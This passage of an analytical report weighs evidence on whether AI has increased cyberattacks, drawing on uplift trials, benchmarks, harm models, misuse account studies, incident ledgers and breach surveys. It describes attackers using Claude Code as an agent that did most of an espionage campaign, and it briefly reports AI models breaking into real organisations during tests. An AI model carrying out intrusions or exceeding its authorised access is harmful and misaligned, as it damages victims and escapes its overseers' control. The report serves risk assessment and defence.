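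Between RAND's studies, the models improved and an agent replaced the person typing questions into a chatbot. A university hacking contest helps show how much the second change can matter. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 contestants a chat assistant for a 24-hour competition with 17 new challenges, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, at a cost of $96.32. Vague prompts and missing context often held the human teams back. Contestants who knew little about hacking but had a lot of experience with AI did surprisingly well, while those with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges.

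The contest had no control group, so it can't quantify uplift. But it suggests that a trial with chatbots partly measures how well people write prompts, and could understate what they would gain from an agent.

IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Less-skilled teams did worse. In RAND's trial, by contrast, the estimated gain was larger for novices. The contest is weaker evidence about cause than a randomized trial, because teams were not assigned at random and those that used AI may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores.

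None of these studies randomly assigned people to use an autonomous agent, which is the comparison most relevant to attackers in late 2026. The participants were also volunteers working on staged targets, so the results don't show how much AI helps a criminal who has to avoid an active defender or negotiate a ransom.

### Google DeepMind's search for the costliest stage

Researchers can also identify which parts of an attack take a lot of resources and test whether AI can do them, without recruiting people. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind took this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and a large set of incident records from Google's security teams, and chose seven common attack patterns: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system until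 it stops working), interception of communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They favoured patterns that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, so the seven are not representative of cybercrime as a whole.

To find the costly stages, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google to study 13 famous attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017 and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The experts estimated how many days each stage would take a typical Google security expert without AI, along with any other expenses. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

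| Stage | What the attacker does | Bottleneck in how many of 13 attacks | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Prepares malicious tools or files | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain control | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% |
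| Command and control | Communicates with the captured machines | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

The most AI can save at any one stage is that stage's share of the total cost, shown in the last column. If AI halved the cost of weaponization and changed nothing else, the average attack would become about 18% cheaper. If it made exploitation free, the saving would be less than 10%. But the shares depend on a small number of cases, and leaving out the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign reduces the share for actions on objectives from 17.6% to 11.0%. The shares also describe exceptional attacks carried out by an expert who could complete every stage. A novice may be unable to complete a stage at any price, so AI help there could matter far more than the stage's share of the cost suggests.

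Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, on 50 challenges linked to the bottlenecks. The challenges came from a private collection, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. It solved 11 of them, including four of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time on operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of the time on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often failed because it made small errors in commands or kept using generic strategies. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at greater scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

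By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google's benchmark, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In a harder second version, it completed none of the 13 challenges from start to finish. The model reached Google's early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the main threshold, which Google defines as enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

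Google's method connects test results to attackers' costs more closely than a plain score does. But experts still have to judge whether solving a challenge would make an attack cheaper, because no human attacker takes part in the test.

### Turning benchmark scores into expected harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on that judgement. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they calculated:

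**Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success**

An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every necessary stage, so the chance of success is a product:

**P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage n | stage n−1)**

The vertical bar means "given that the attacker has completed". The researchers first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate all these quantities for a world without useful AI. They then asked how the quantities would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular benchmark tasks.

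The tasks came from Cybench, which has 40 CTF tasks, and BountyBench, which has 40 vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark to represent levels of AI capability. An expert might then have to estimate how likely an attacker is to get into a small company's network using a model that can solve one of these tasks and all the easier ones.

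Nine security experts answered such questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies by attackers in the middle of a five-level scale of ability. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten quantities at each of five capability levels. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value was in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. A computer then repeatedly picked one expert, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. The results formed a distribution of possible harm.

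A simplified ransomware example shows how the estimates combine. All its figures are invented. The last column gives each estimate's share of the increase, measured on a logarithmic scale because the estimates multiply.

| Estimate (invented figures) | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 30% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 13% |
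| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 30% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 13% |
| Chance of stealing and encrypting files | 50% | 55% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 7% |
| **Expected annual harm** | **$20 million** | **$78 million** | **3.9** | **100%** |

No single estimate in the table more than doubles the risk, but together they almost quadruple it. The three chances of success account for half of the increase, but the number of attackers could change the total the most. If one expert thinks AI will raise that number to 1,000 instead of 150, expected harm becomes $523 million. Raising the chance of stealing and encrypting files from 55% to 100% would bring the total to only $143 million.

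The real experts' answers had the same weakness. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the harm per attack, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. In their distribution of total harm, a few very high estimates pulled the mean above the range containing the middle half of the values.

Across all nine scenarios, no single factor explained most of the increase in risk, and all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty. The estimates depended heavily on who made them. To cover the other scenarios with fewer resources, Murray and colleagues used a language model to play five security experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two groups, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large.

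Expected harm was higher in seven of the nine modeled scenarios when attackers used the best AI available in October 2025. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. The apparent decreases in harm from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies are doubtful. The simulated experts' responses raised the possibility that AI tools hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those for attacks without AI, which by itself lowered the averages. The researchers advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

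The phishing result is also less reliable than it looks, because neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. The simulated experts had to use a model's performance on hacking tasks to estimate how well it would write deceptive emails.

All the estimates of AI's effect assume that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted access to the model and makes full use of it. Actual harm could stay well below these estimates as long as many attackers use weaker models or none.

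## Reported attacks that name AI

The most direct evidence of how many attackers use AI, as opposed to how much it could help them, comes from counts of attacks labelled as involving AI. AI companies, governments and the compilers of public ledgers look for different signs of AI and set different conditions for counting an attack, so their figures can't simply be added together.

### What AI companies find in their logs

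An AI company usually learns about an attacker from the attacker's account. At Anthropic, automated safeguards flag suspicious use and a threat intelligence team investigates. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the researchers included only those with enough detail to match the user's behaviour to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue. This selection probably favours heavy users, because a few short exchanges provide little behaviour to classify.

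The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, an intruder's immediate aims, such as avoiding detection or stealing data. Together, the users sought help with all 14, but most wanted it for preparation. Of the 832 users, 560 (67%) used AI to develop malicious software, and 65% used it to make malicious files harder to recognise. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine in a victim's network to another. Four tactics that mostly come late in an attack, including lateral movement and the removal of stolen data, made up 8.7% of the recorded behaviour.

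Over the year, activity shifted slightly towards live intrusions. Searching a victim's system for user accounts became 8.9% more common between the first six months and the second, while attack tool development fell by 12%. The researchers also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, the model's potential contribution, and actual or possible damage. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%.

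That last rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of it. The score also gives more points for agentic tools such as Claude Code than for a chat window, so switching tools could raise it, although users of different tools had similar scores. Because 56% is a share of a selected sample, it doesn't show whether the total number of attackers grew.

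The study also doesn't count victims. A user who wrote working malware could score highly even if Anthropic had no evidence that anyone deployed it, and Guru and colleagues state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. About 80% of the users worked with Claude Code, an agentic tool, but most of their requests were still for preparation, so the use of such a tool doesn't mean that AI ran the attack.

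In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a very different case, an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The attackers had built an agentic attack framework around Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how they divided the work.

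| Stage | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the campaign |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Break-in | Found flaws and developed exploits | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Movement through the network | Collected and tested login details | Approved access to the most sensitive systems |
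| Theft of data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Approved what to take |
| Record-keeping | Documented the campaign | No reported role |

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. It bases this on the volume and pattern of requests and on their speed, which reached several operations per second. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

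AI's share of the labour doesn't measure uplift, though. The group was well resourced and might have attacked the same organisations by hand with a larger team. Its framework relied overwhelmingly on standard security tools that anyone can obtain, and the labour estimate leaves out the work of building that framework. The clearest gain was probably in scale, because a few operators could run many intrusions at once.

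Most of the intrusions seem to have failed. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successes among the 30 targets, or about one in six if a handful means five. Nobody knows how many a human team would have broken into, so even an exact figure wouldn't show whether AI made success more likely. Claude also made the operators' work harder by reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but the models available in late 2026 are much stronger.

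Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100, although it had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because the AI chose and carried out one step after another. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for this behaviour, so a record organised by technique can easily omit the most important change.

The campaign came to light because its sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. A smaller or slower operation might have escaped notice.

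OpenAI and Google also publish accounts of misuse, which have shaped the public record for years. Eight of the 27 attacks that *AI Hacking Incidents* lists for 2024 involve ChatGPT, five of them in February. It classes the AI in all eight as an assistant to a human. In November 2025, Google warned of malicious software that calls a language model while it runs, according to news articles collected in OECD's *AI-Powered Malware Enables Adaptive Cyberattacks* (2025). A year later, Google had found hackers using AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) connects that case with PentAGI, a publicly available attack framework.

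Some intrusions disclosed in 2026 involved no human attacker. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic said its own models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. These real intrusions show that the models' skills work outside the laboratory, but they are not evidence that criminals have adopted AI.

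A single company report can change a count considerably. Malpedia, an index of malicious software and the groups behind it, attaches 37 labels for separate actors to a misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Some of these actors may not be hackers, but counting each label as a case would add more cases than the ledger has for all of 2024.

Security firms examine victims' systems and the attackers' own servers, so they can detect attackers whom the AI companies miss. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft linked to the CyberStrikeAI framework. The attacker reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. Neither case has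 a comparison with a similar attack done without AI, but both fit the pattern of GTG-1002, in which one or a few people attempt more than they could manage by hand.

### What governments have confirmed

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks by AI agents in late November 2026. Its advisory of 24 November, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, reported that the agents had got into the victims' systems in every case the agency knew of. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, told the public broadcaster SRF that four of five attacks had succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The agency has not explained why the count changed.

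The four successes in five reported attempts can't be treated as a success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily, according to The Hacker News. An organisation is much more likely to report a break-in than a failed attempt, which it may never notice. Suppose agents had attacked 1,000 Swiss organisations and broken into eight. If four of those eight and one of the other 992 had reported it, the agency would have had the same record, but the true success rate would have been 0.8%.

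The Swiss agency said such agents generally exploit default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws, but find them in a fraction of the time a person would need. In an interview covered by Constantin (2026) in *Swiss cyber chief*, Schütz likewise said that agents "cannot get into a system" unless it has a flaw. The agency also found that the number of AI attack agents accessible online had almost doubled since October, but this doesn't show how many people used them.

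Other European agencies reported similar attacks that week. Italy's incident response team had directly observed AI agents breaking into many systems within a few hours, and its British counterpart noted a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The European Commission detected an attack on its own systems on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four days later after an initial investigation, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It told the public only on 19 November, after the news outlet Politico had broken the story. The attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). The Commission's spokesperson said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but declined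 to name it. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX, an open-source framework released in July that runs on commercial AI models.

Investigators at first found no sign of a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole. *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by 24 November they had established that the attack exposed the names and email addresses of users of EU Academy, a Commission website. The case is strong evidence that an AI-assisted attack did real damage to a large institution. It reveals much less than the GTG-1002 report about how the work was split between humans and AI, because the Commission hasn't said which steps the AI carried out.

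The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts reviews for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* in November 2026. GAO staff reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed specialists and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They concluded that AI increases the reach and impact of traditional attacks, and identified an emerging trend of AI agents carrying out several stages of an attack with little human input.

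GAO's conclusion adds less new evidence than the office's authority might suggest, because its two main examples come from industry reporting. In the first, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In the second, from June, an attacker used AI agents to test malicious software against security products. The attacker ran those tests in their own test environments, so the case shows preparation for an attack but no victim. The experts GAO consulted also named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge and noted that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing generative AI's offensive abilities.

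### How ledgers decide what to include

The ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* collects cases from all these sources. Each entry is one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has described in public and in which AI use is either stated or credibly suspected. The ledger sorts the entries into three grades:

- **Confirmed** (146 of 289): the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as provider logs or recovered prompts.
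- **Strong** (110): a credible firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as code that appears to come from a language model.
- **Suspected** (33): AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim.

Even a confirmed case may have only one source. Of the 289 cases, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 are known only through another incident database.

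The ledger also records how much of each attack the AI ran. In the table, "AI did attack work" combines the autonomous and semi-autonomous cases.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI assisted a person | AI did attack work | Share in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 98 | 79 | 45% |

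The early entries have little to do with what hacking tests measure. All five cases from 2023 and at least ten of the 27 from 2024 involve faked faces or voices, such as calls in which a criminal imitated a chief executive. These are frauds against people, which no cyber range tests for, so comparing the 2023 and 2026 counts partly means comparing different kinds of crime.

Miessler (2026) also started the ledger late, introducing it in November 2026 in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* after a few weeks of work. Most of the record is therefore retrospective, and an obscure report from 2023 is easier to miss than a recent one, which would exaggerate the growth in reported attacks. The newest cases are incomplete too, because the ledger's 17 November count came too early to include the attack on the Commission, which became public two days later, or the five in Switzerland.

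General databases of AI incidents cover far more than hacking and use different criteria for inclusion. In 2025, the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of harm from AI, had 1,140 incidents, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's mostly automated monitor was adding about 330 incident reports a month, more than the hacking ledger has collected in total since 2023.

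*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's rules for including an event. An editor has to identify a specific event and a harm or near harm, then ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If so, the event doesn't qualify.

| Source | What one entry covers | What role AI must have | Must there be harm? |
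|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | One reported operation | Stated or credibly suspected use | No, failed attempts count |
| AI Incident Database | One event or traceable episode | Harm probably different or absent without AI | Yes, or a near miss |
| OECD monitor | One event, with the news articles about it | AI led to the harm | Yes, for an "incident" |

If a gang uses a chatbot to correct the grammar in its deceptive emails, the hacking ledger can include the attack once someone reports the use of AI. The AI Incident Database should leave it out if the emails would have worked anyway. The second rule is closer to the idea of uplift because it depends on what AI changed. However, an editor usually has to judge this from a press report, and the database records allegations without independently checking each one.

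What each source counts as one incident matters as much. If GTG-1002 broke into five organisations, a breach total would include five events, while the hacking ledger would have one entry for the whole operation. The AI Incident Database allows a record for a campaign as well as separate records for the events within it, so it could have from one to six records.

A company's own description of an attack can pass into an incident database. The OECD monitor's entry *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) repeats Anthropic's 80–90% figure, taken from a news article, to explain why the GTG-1002 campaign is classed as an incident. The classification is reasonable, but it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's account. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a separate collection of cases involving AI agents, warns that "Counts track who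 publishes, not who gets attacked," which applies to all these sources.

### A minimum level of use and a change in AI's role

More reporting could explain much of the growth in the ledger's total, but it is a weaker explanation for the change in what AI does in the attacks. For every 100 attacks in which AI only assisted, there were about 19 in 2025 and 81 in 2026 in which it did attack work. Journalists and security firms probably prefer to write about autonomous attacks, but a constant preference would inflate the ratio in both years and could not produce the rise. The preference would have had to become about four times stronger in one year to explain the whole rise.

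Weak cases don't explain the increase either. Even if all 33 suspected entries were wrong, and all were 2026 attacks in which AI supposedly did attack work, the 2026 share would be 32%, still twice the 2025 share. Investigators may credit AI with a larger role now that agents are in the news, and the ledger can't rule that out. But in a growing number of cases they have identified the software. Miessler's companion index covers 154 open-source frameworks for attacks by AI agents. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and seven are tied to confirmed breaches.

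The level of AI use is much less certain than its direction. The 146 confirmed attacks are a reasonable minimum for the number of operations in which attackers have used AI since 2023, but the true number is almost certainly far higher. Anthropic's study alone covers 832 accounts from one company and one year, nearly three times as many as all the attacks in the ledger. One operation may use several accounts, and some users never attack anyone, but a gap that large suggests that most malicious use never appears as a published case. The ledger also doesn't record whether an attack would have failed without AI, so its count gives no minimum for the damage that AI made possible.

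The account study and the ledger seem to conflict on how often AI carries out attacks. Only 6.5% of the banned users sought help with moving through a victim's network, whereas AI did attack work in 45% of the ledger's cases for 2026. The figures differ partly because attack work also includes finding a weakness and breaking in, and probably partly because a banned user who wrote some malware rarely makes the news. Timing also contributes, because the study ended in March 2026, four months before the release of ARTEX.

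## Breach totals, responders' caseloads and victim surveys

Unlabelled totals include a breach even if nobody recognised the AI, so they should rise if AI has greatly increased the number of successful attacks. The size of the rise depends on how many attackers use AI and how much it helps them. Let a be the share of attempts that use AI, and m the factor by which AI multiplies those attackers' chance of success. Compared with a world in which nobody uses AI:

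**Total with AI ÷ total without AI = 1 + a × (m − 1)**

If the number of attempts, the quality of defences and the share of attacks that victims discover all stay the same, and AI triples the chance of success in the 20% of attempts that use it, the total number of recorded breaches rises by 40%. If only 2% of attempts use AI, the total rises by 4%, which most surveys couldn't distinguish from chance. A flat total can therefore be evidence against a large effect on attacks overall, but a few early users could still be benefiting greatly.

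### Breach data and business surveys from 2025

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, incident responders and insurance brokers, and covers cases from 145 countries. Verizon calls an event an incident if it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. It counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. A flood of traffic that knocks a website offline is usually an incident but not a breach.

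The total of more than 22,000 breaches is the highest in any edition, but that doesn't show breaches became more common, because a new contributor adds cases even if the amount of crime stays the same. The industry figures suggest how much the source of the cases matters. Among small and medium-sized businesses, 99% of the recorded incidents were confirmed breaches, compared with 34% in finance and insurance. This is probably because contributors seldom hear about an attack on a small business unless the business lost data, not because small businesses lose data three times as often when attacked.

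The percentages within the sample are more informative than the total. Software flaws were the largest category for the first time in the report's 19 editions, at 31% of breaches, while stolen credentials fell to 13%. AI help with writing exploits could produce this pattern, but the dates make it unlikely to be the main cause. Verizon says the data cover October 2024 to November 2025, while Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says November 2024 to October 2025. Either way, the data end months before Mythos Preview was released, and Help Net Security notes that they predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

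Slower repairs are a simpler explanation. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median organisation had 50% more of them to fix. The fall in stolen credentials is partly due to a change in classification. Verizon began to treat pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win the victim's trust, as a separate way in, which moved some cases out of the credentials category.

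Verizon's figures on attack type also changed too early for AI to be the obvious cause. "System intrusion", the category for complex attacks that combine hacking and malicious software, made up 36% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 53% in 2025 and 61% in 2026. The larger increase came in the 2025 edition. When that edition's data period ended, about a year before the 2026 edition's, no model had completed an expert task in AISI's suite.

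Attackers were using AI by 2025. According to Verizon, the median attacker it studied had sought AI help with 15 documented techniques. But less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware involved techniques that were rare in existing malware.

A different sample can reverse the ranking of causes. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), which covers the security firm's own casework for 2025, the most common way in was a valid account without a second login step, at 43.9% of incidents. The firm also found that attackers had exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, more than double the 71 in 2024. This count includes flaws regardless of which tools the attackers used, but it doesn't measure the number of victims, so a flaw used against one company adds as much to it as a flaw used against thousands.

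The UK government surveys organisations directly, so its figures don't depend on who contributes cases. The pollster Ipsos carried out fieldwork for DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) between August and December 2025. The survey found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, the same as the year before and down from 50% in 2023/2024.

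The lack of change is informative because the survey would probably have detected a rise of much more than four points in the overall figure. The statisticians judged a four-point fall significant when the share of businesses reporting phishing, or deceptive messages, went from 42% to 38% over two years. Readers have to work out some of this themselves. In March 2026 the UK's statistics regulator, the Office for Statistics Regulation, used its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) to tell the science ministry to state the margins of error plainly.

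The 43% figure mostly measures phishing. Of the businesses that identified any breach or attack, 51% had experienced phishing and nothing else. The median cost of the most disruptive breach or attack was £0. Cyber crime other than phishing is closer to the intrusions that cyber ranges simulate. It affected 3% of businesses, compared with 4% the year before and 3% the year before that. If this rate had doubled to 6%, and every additional victim would otherwise have reported no breach or attack, the overall figure would have risen only to 46%, a change the survey could easily miss.

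The 43% figure also doesn't measure how often each victim was attacked. Businesses that suffered cyber crime had a median of three crimes in the year but a mean of 19, so a small group suffered far more than most. Attacks on that group could double without changing the 43%. In interviews for the survey, some organisations said that phishing had become easier for attackers and that they thought attacks had increased.

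Two sound figures on ransomware can seem to conflict. Ransomware rose from 44% to 48% of breaches in Verizon's data, while the share of UK businesses reporting a ransomware attack fell from 3% to 1%. Verizon's figure is a share of breaches, so it can rise when other kinds of breach become less common in its sample, even if ransomware doesn't spread. The British figure is the better guide to a business's risk, although it covers one country and rests on a small number of victims.

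Better defences may have hidden some effect of AI. The share of the smallest British businesses requiring a second login step rose from 35% to 43% in a year. But small businesses above that size became less likely to have a formal security policy, so the survey doesn't show a general improvement in defences that would offset a large rise in successful attacks.

### What the polls of US adults could have detected

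The Epoch AI and Ipsos polls of June and September 2026 are more relevant to recent models. Edelman compared September with the time when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and found no detectable increase in incidents. How large an increase this rules out depends on how many people answered and how common incidents were to begin with.

For two polls of equal size, the smallest rise that a standard test would detect four times in five is:

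**d = 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]**

Here p₁ is the share of adults affected in June, p₂ = p₁ + d is the share in September, and n is the effective number of respondents in each poll. The number 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. The effective number of respondents is lower than the actual number because pollsters give some answers more weight than others to match the population, which makes the estimates less precise.

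The table assumes an effective sample of 1,600 in each poll. This figure is illustrative, but it would be reasonable for a survey the size of the one in Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), for which Ipsos questioned 2,015 adults in October. The shares affected in June are also assumptions. The highest, 32%, is Pew's past-year figure for online scams and attacks.

| Share affected in June (assumed) | Smallest detectable rise | Increase relative to June |
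|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 points | 125% |
| 5% | 2.4 points | 48% |
| 10% | 3.2 points | 32% |
| 20% | 4.1 points | 20% |
| 32% | 4.7 points | 15% |

On these assumptions, the polls could detect a modest rise in a crime as common as card fraud, but an attack that affects 1% of adults would have to become more than twice as common before the polls could be expected to show the increase.

The true thresholds could be higher, because weighting can make a survey less precise. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) uses a survey of 4,682 US adults with a margin of error of 1.91 points, which makes it about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,630. If weighting reduced the effective sample size of the Epoch AI polls by the same proportion, their 2,015 respondents would be equivalent to a simple random sample of about 1,130, and the detectable rises would be roughly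 a fifth larger.

Survey questions that cover a long period can also make a recent rise in attacks hard to detect. If people report on the previous 12 months, a June poll and a September poll share nine months. A doubling of attacks after June would therefore raise the 12-month total by only about 25%. If 10% of adults were affected at first, the September figure would be around 12%, and the polls would probably miss the change.

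Survey results change even more slowly when the question covers a person's whole life. Consumer Reports found that 17% of adults had at some time lost money to a cyberattack or digital scam, at least temporarily. If those victims had accumulated evenly over ten years, doubling the rate for three months would add about 0.4 percentage points, well within the survey's margin of error.

The Epoch AI polls are good evidence against a sharp summer rise in the incidents that ordinary Americans often notice, but much weaker evidence about break-ins at companies. An employee may never learn that an intruder was in the company's network, and a customer whose data was stolen may not hear about it for months. The September poll also came too early to cover October.

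### The October rise in responders' caseloads

The Reuters survey in Claims Journal covers 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms in the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan. Many put October's increase in breaches between 30% and 100%. Individual answers vary more widely than that, partly because the firms counted different things. The table also includes Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, whose figure comes from a blog post.

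| Firm | What it counted | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Five times as many | Not stated |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Three times as many | Not stated |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | Three times as many | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents | More than double | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents | Up 72% | October 2025 |
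| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | Up about two-thirds | October 2025 or another comparable period |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | Up 41%, severe cases level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents | Flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents | Flat | October 2025 |
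| SentinelOne | Incidents and requests | Highest in its history | All earlier months |
| Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, NTT | No figures given | Described as rising | Not stated |

Seven firms (Sygnia, Kroll, LevelBlue, Rapid7, Booz Allen Hamilton, Sophos and Huntress) compared their number of incidents or attacks with the same month a year earlier. Their median increase was 41%. Including the three firms that reported rises of about two-thirds brings the median to just over 60%, but those three used a mixture of measures and baselines. Both medians are large, though well below the increase at Sygnia, where the number tripled.

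News coverage soon favoured the higher end of the range. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, first reported that breaches had doubled since the previous year, and only in the next paragraph gave the range as an increase of 30% to 100%.

A comparison with the previous October can't show when the increase happened. Rapid7 described its 41% increase as the result of a year-long climb, and steady growth of 2.9% a month would be enough to produce it. Cisco's figure is better evidence of a sudden change. If its caseload had grown by 5% every month from January, October would have been only about 23% above the average for those ten months. Cisco reported an October caseload more than twice its 2026 average, so gradual growth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

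Calls for help are a poor substitute for confirmed breaches, because a victim that one firm turns away will call another, and several firms may record the same breach. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the whole first half of the year. If half the firms a victim tries are full, it will make two calls on average to find help, so calls can double without any increase in victims.

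Public alarm can also raise the number of calls. On 21 October, European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. News like this can lead organisations to request an investigation even if nobody has broken in. The fivefold and threefold increases at GuidePoint and Wiz could include many such requests.

Capacity affects confirmed cases in the opposite direction. A firm with no free staff can't take on more cases, so its caseload stops rising even as the number of victims keeps growing. Palo Alto Networks described an "acute capacity crunch" across the industry. Demand for the busiest responders may have grown more than their caseloads did.

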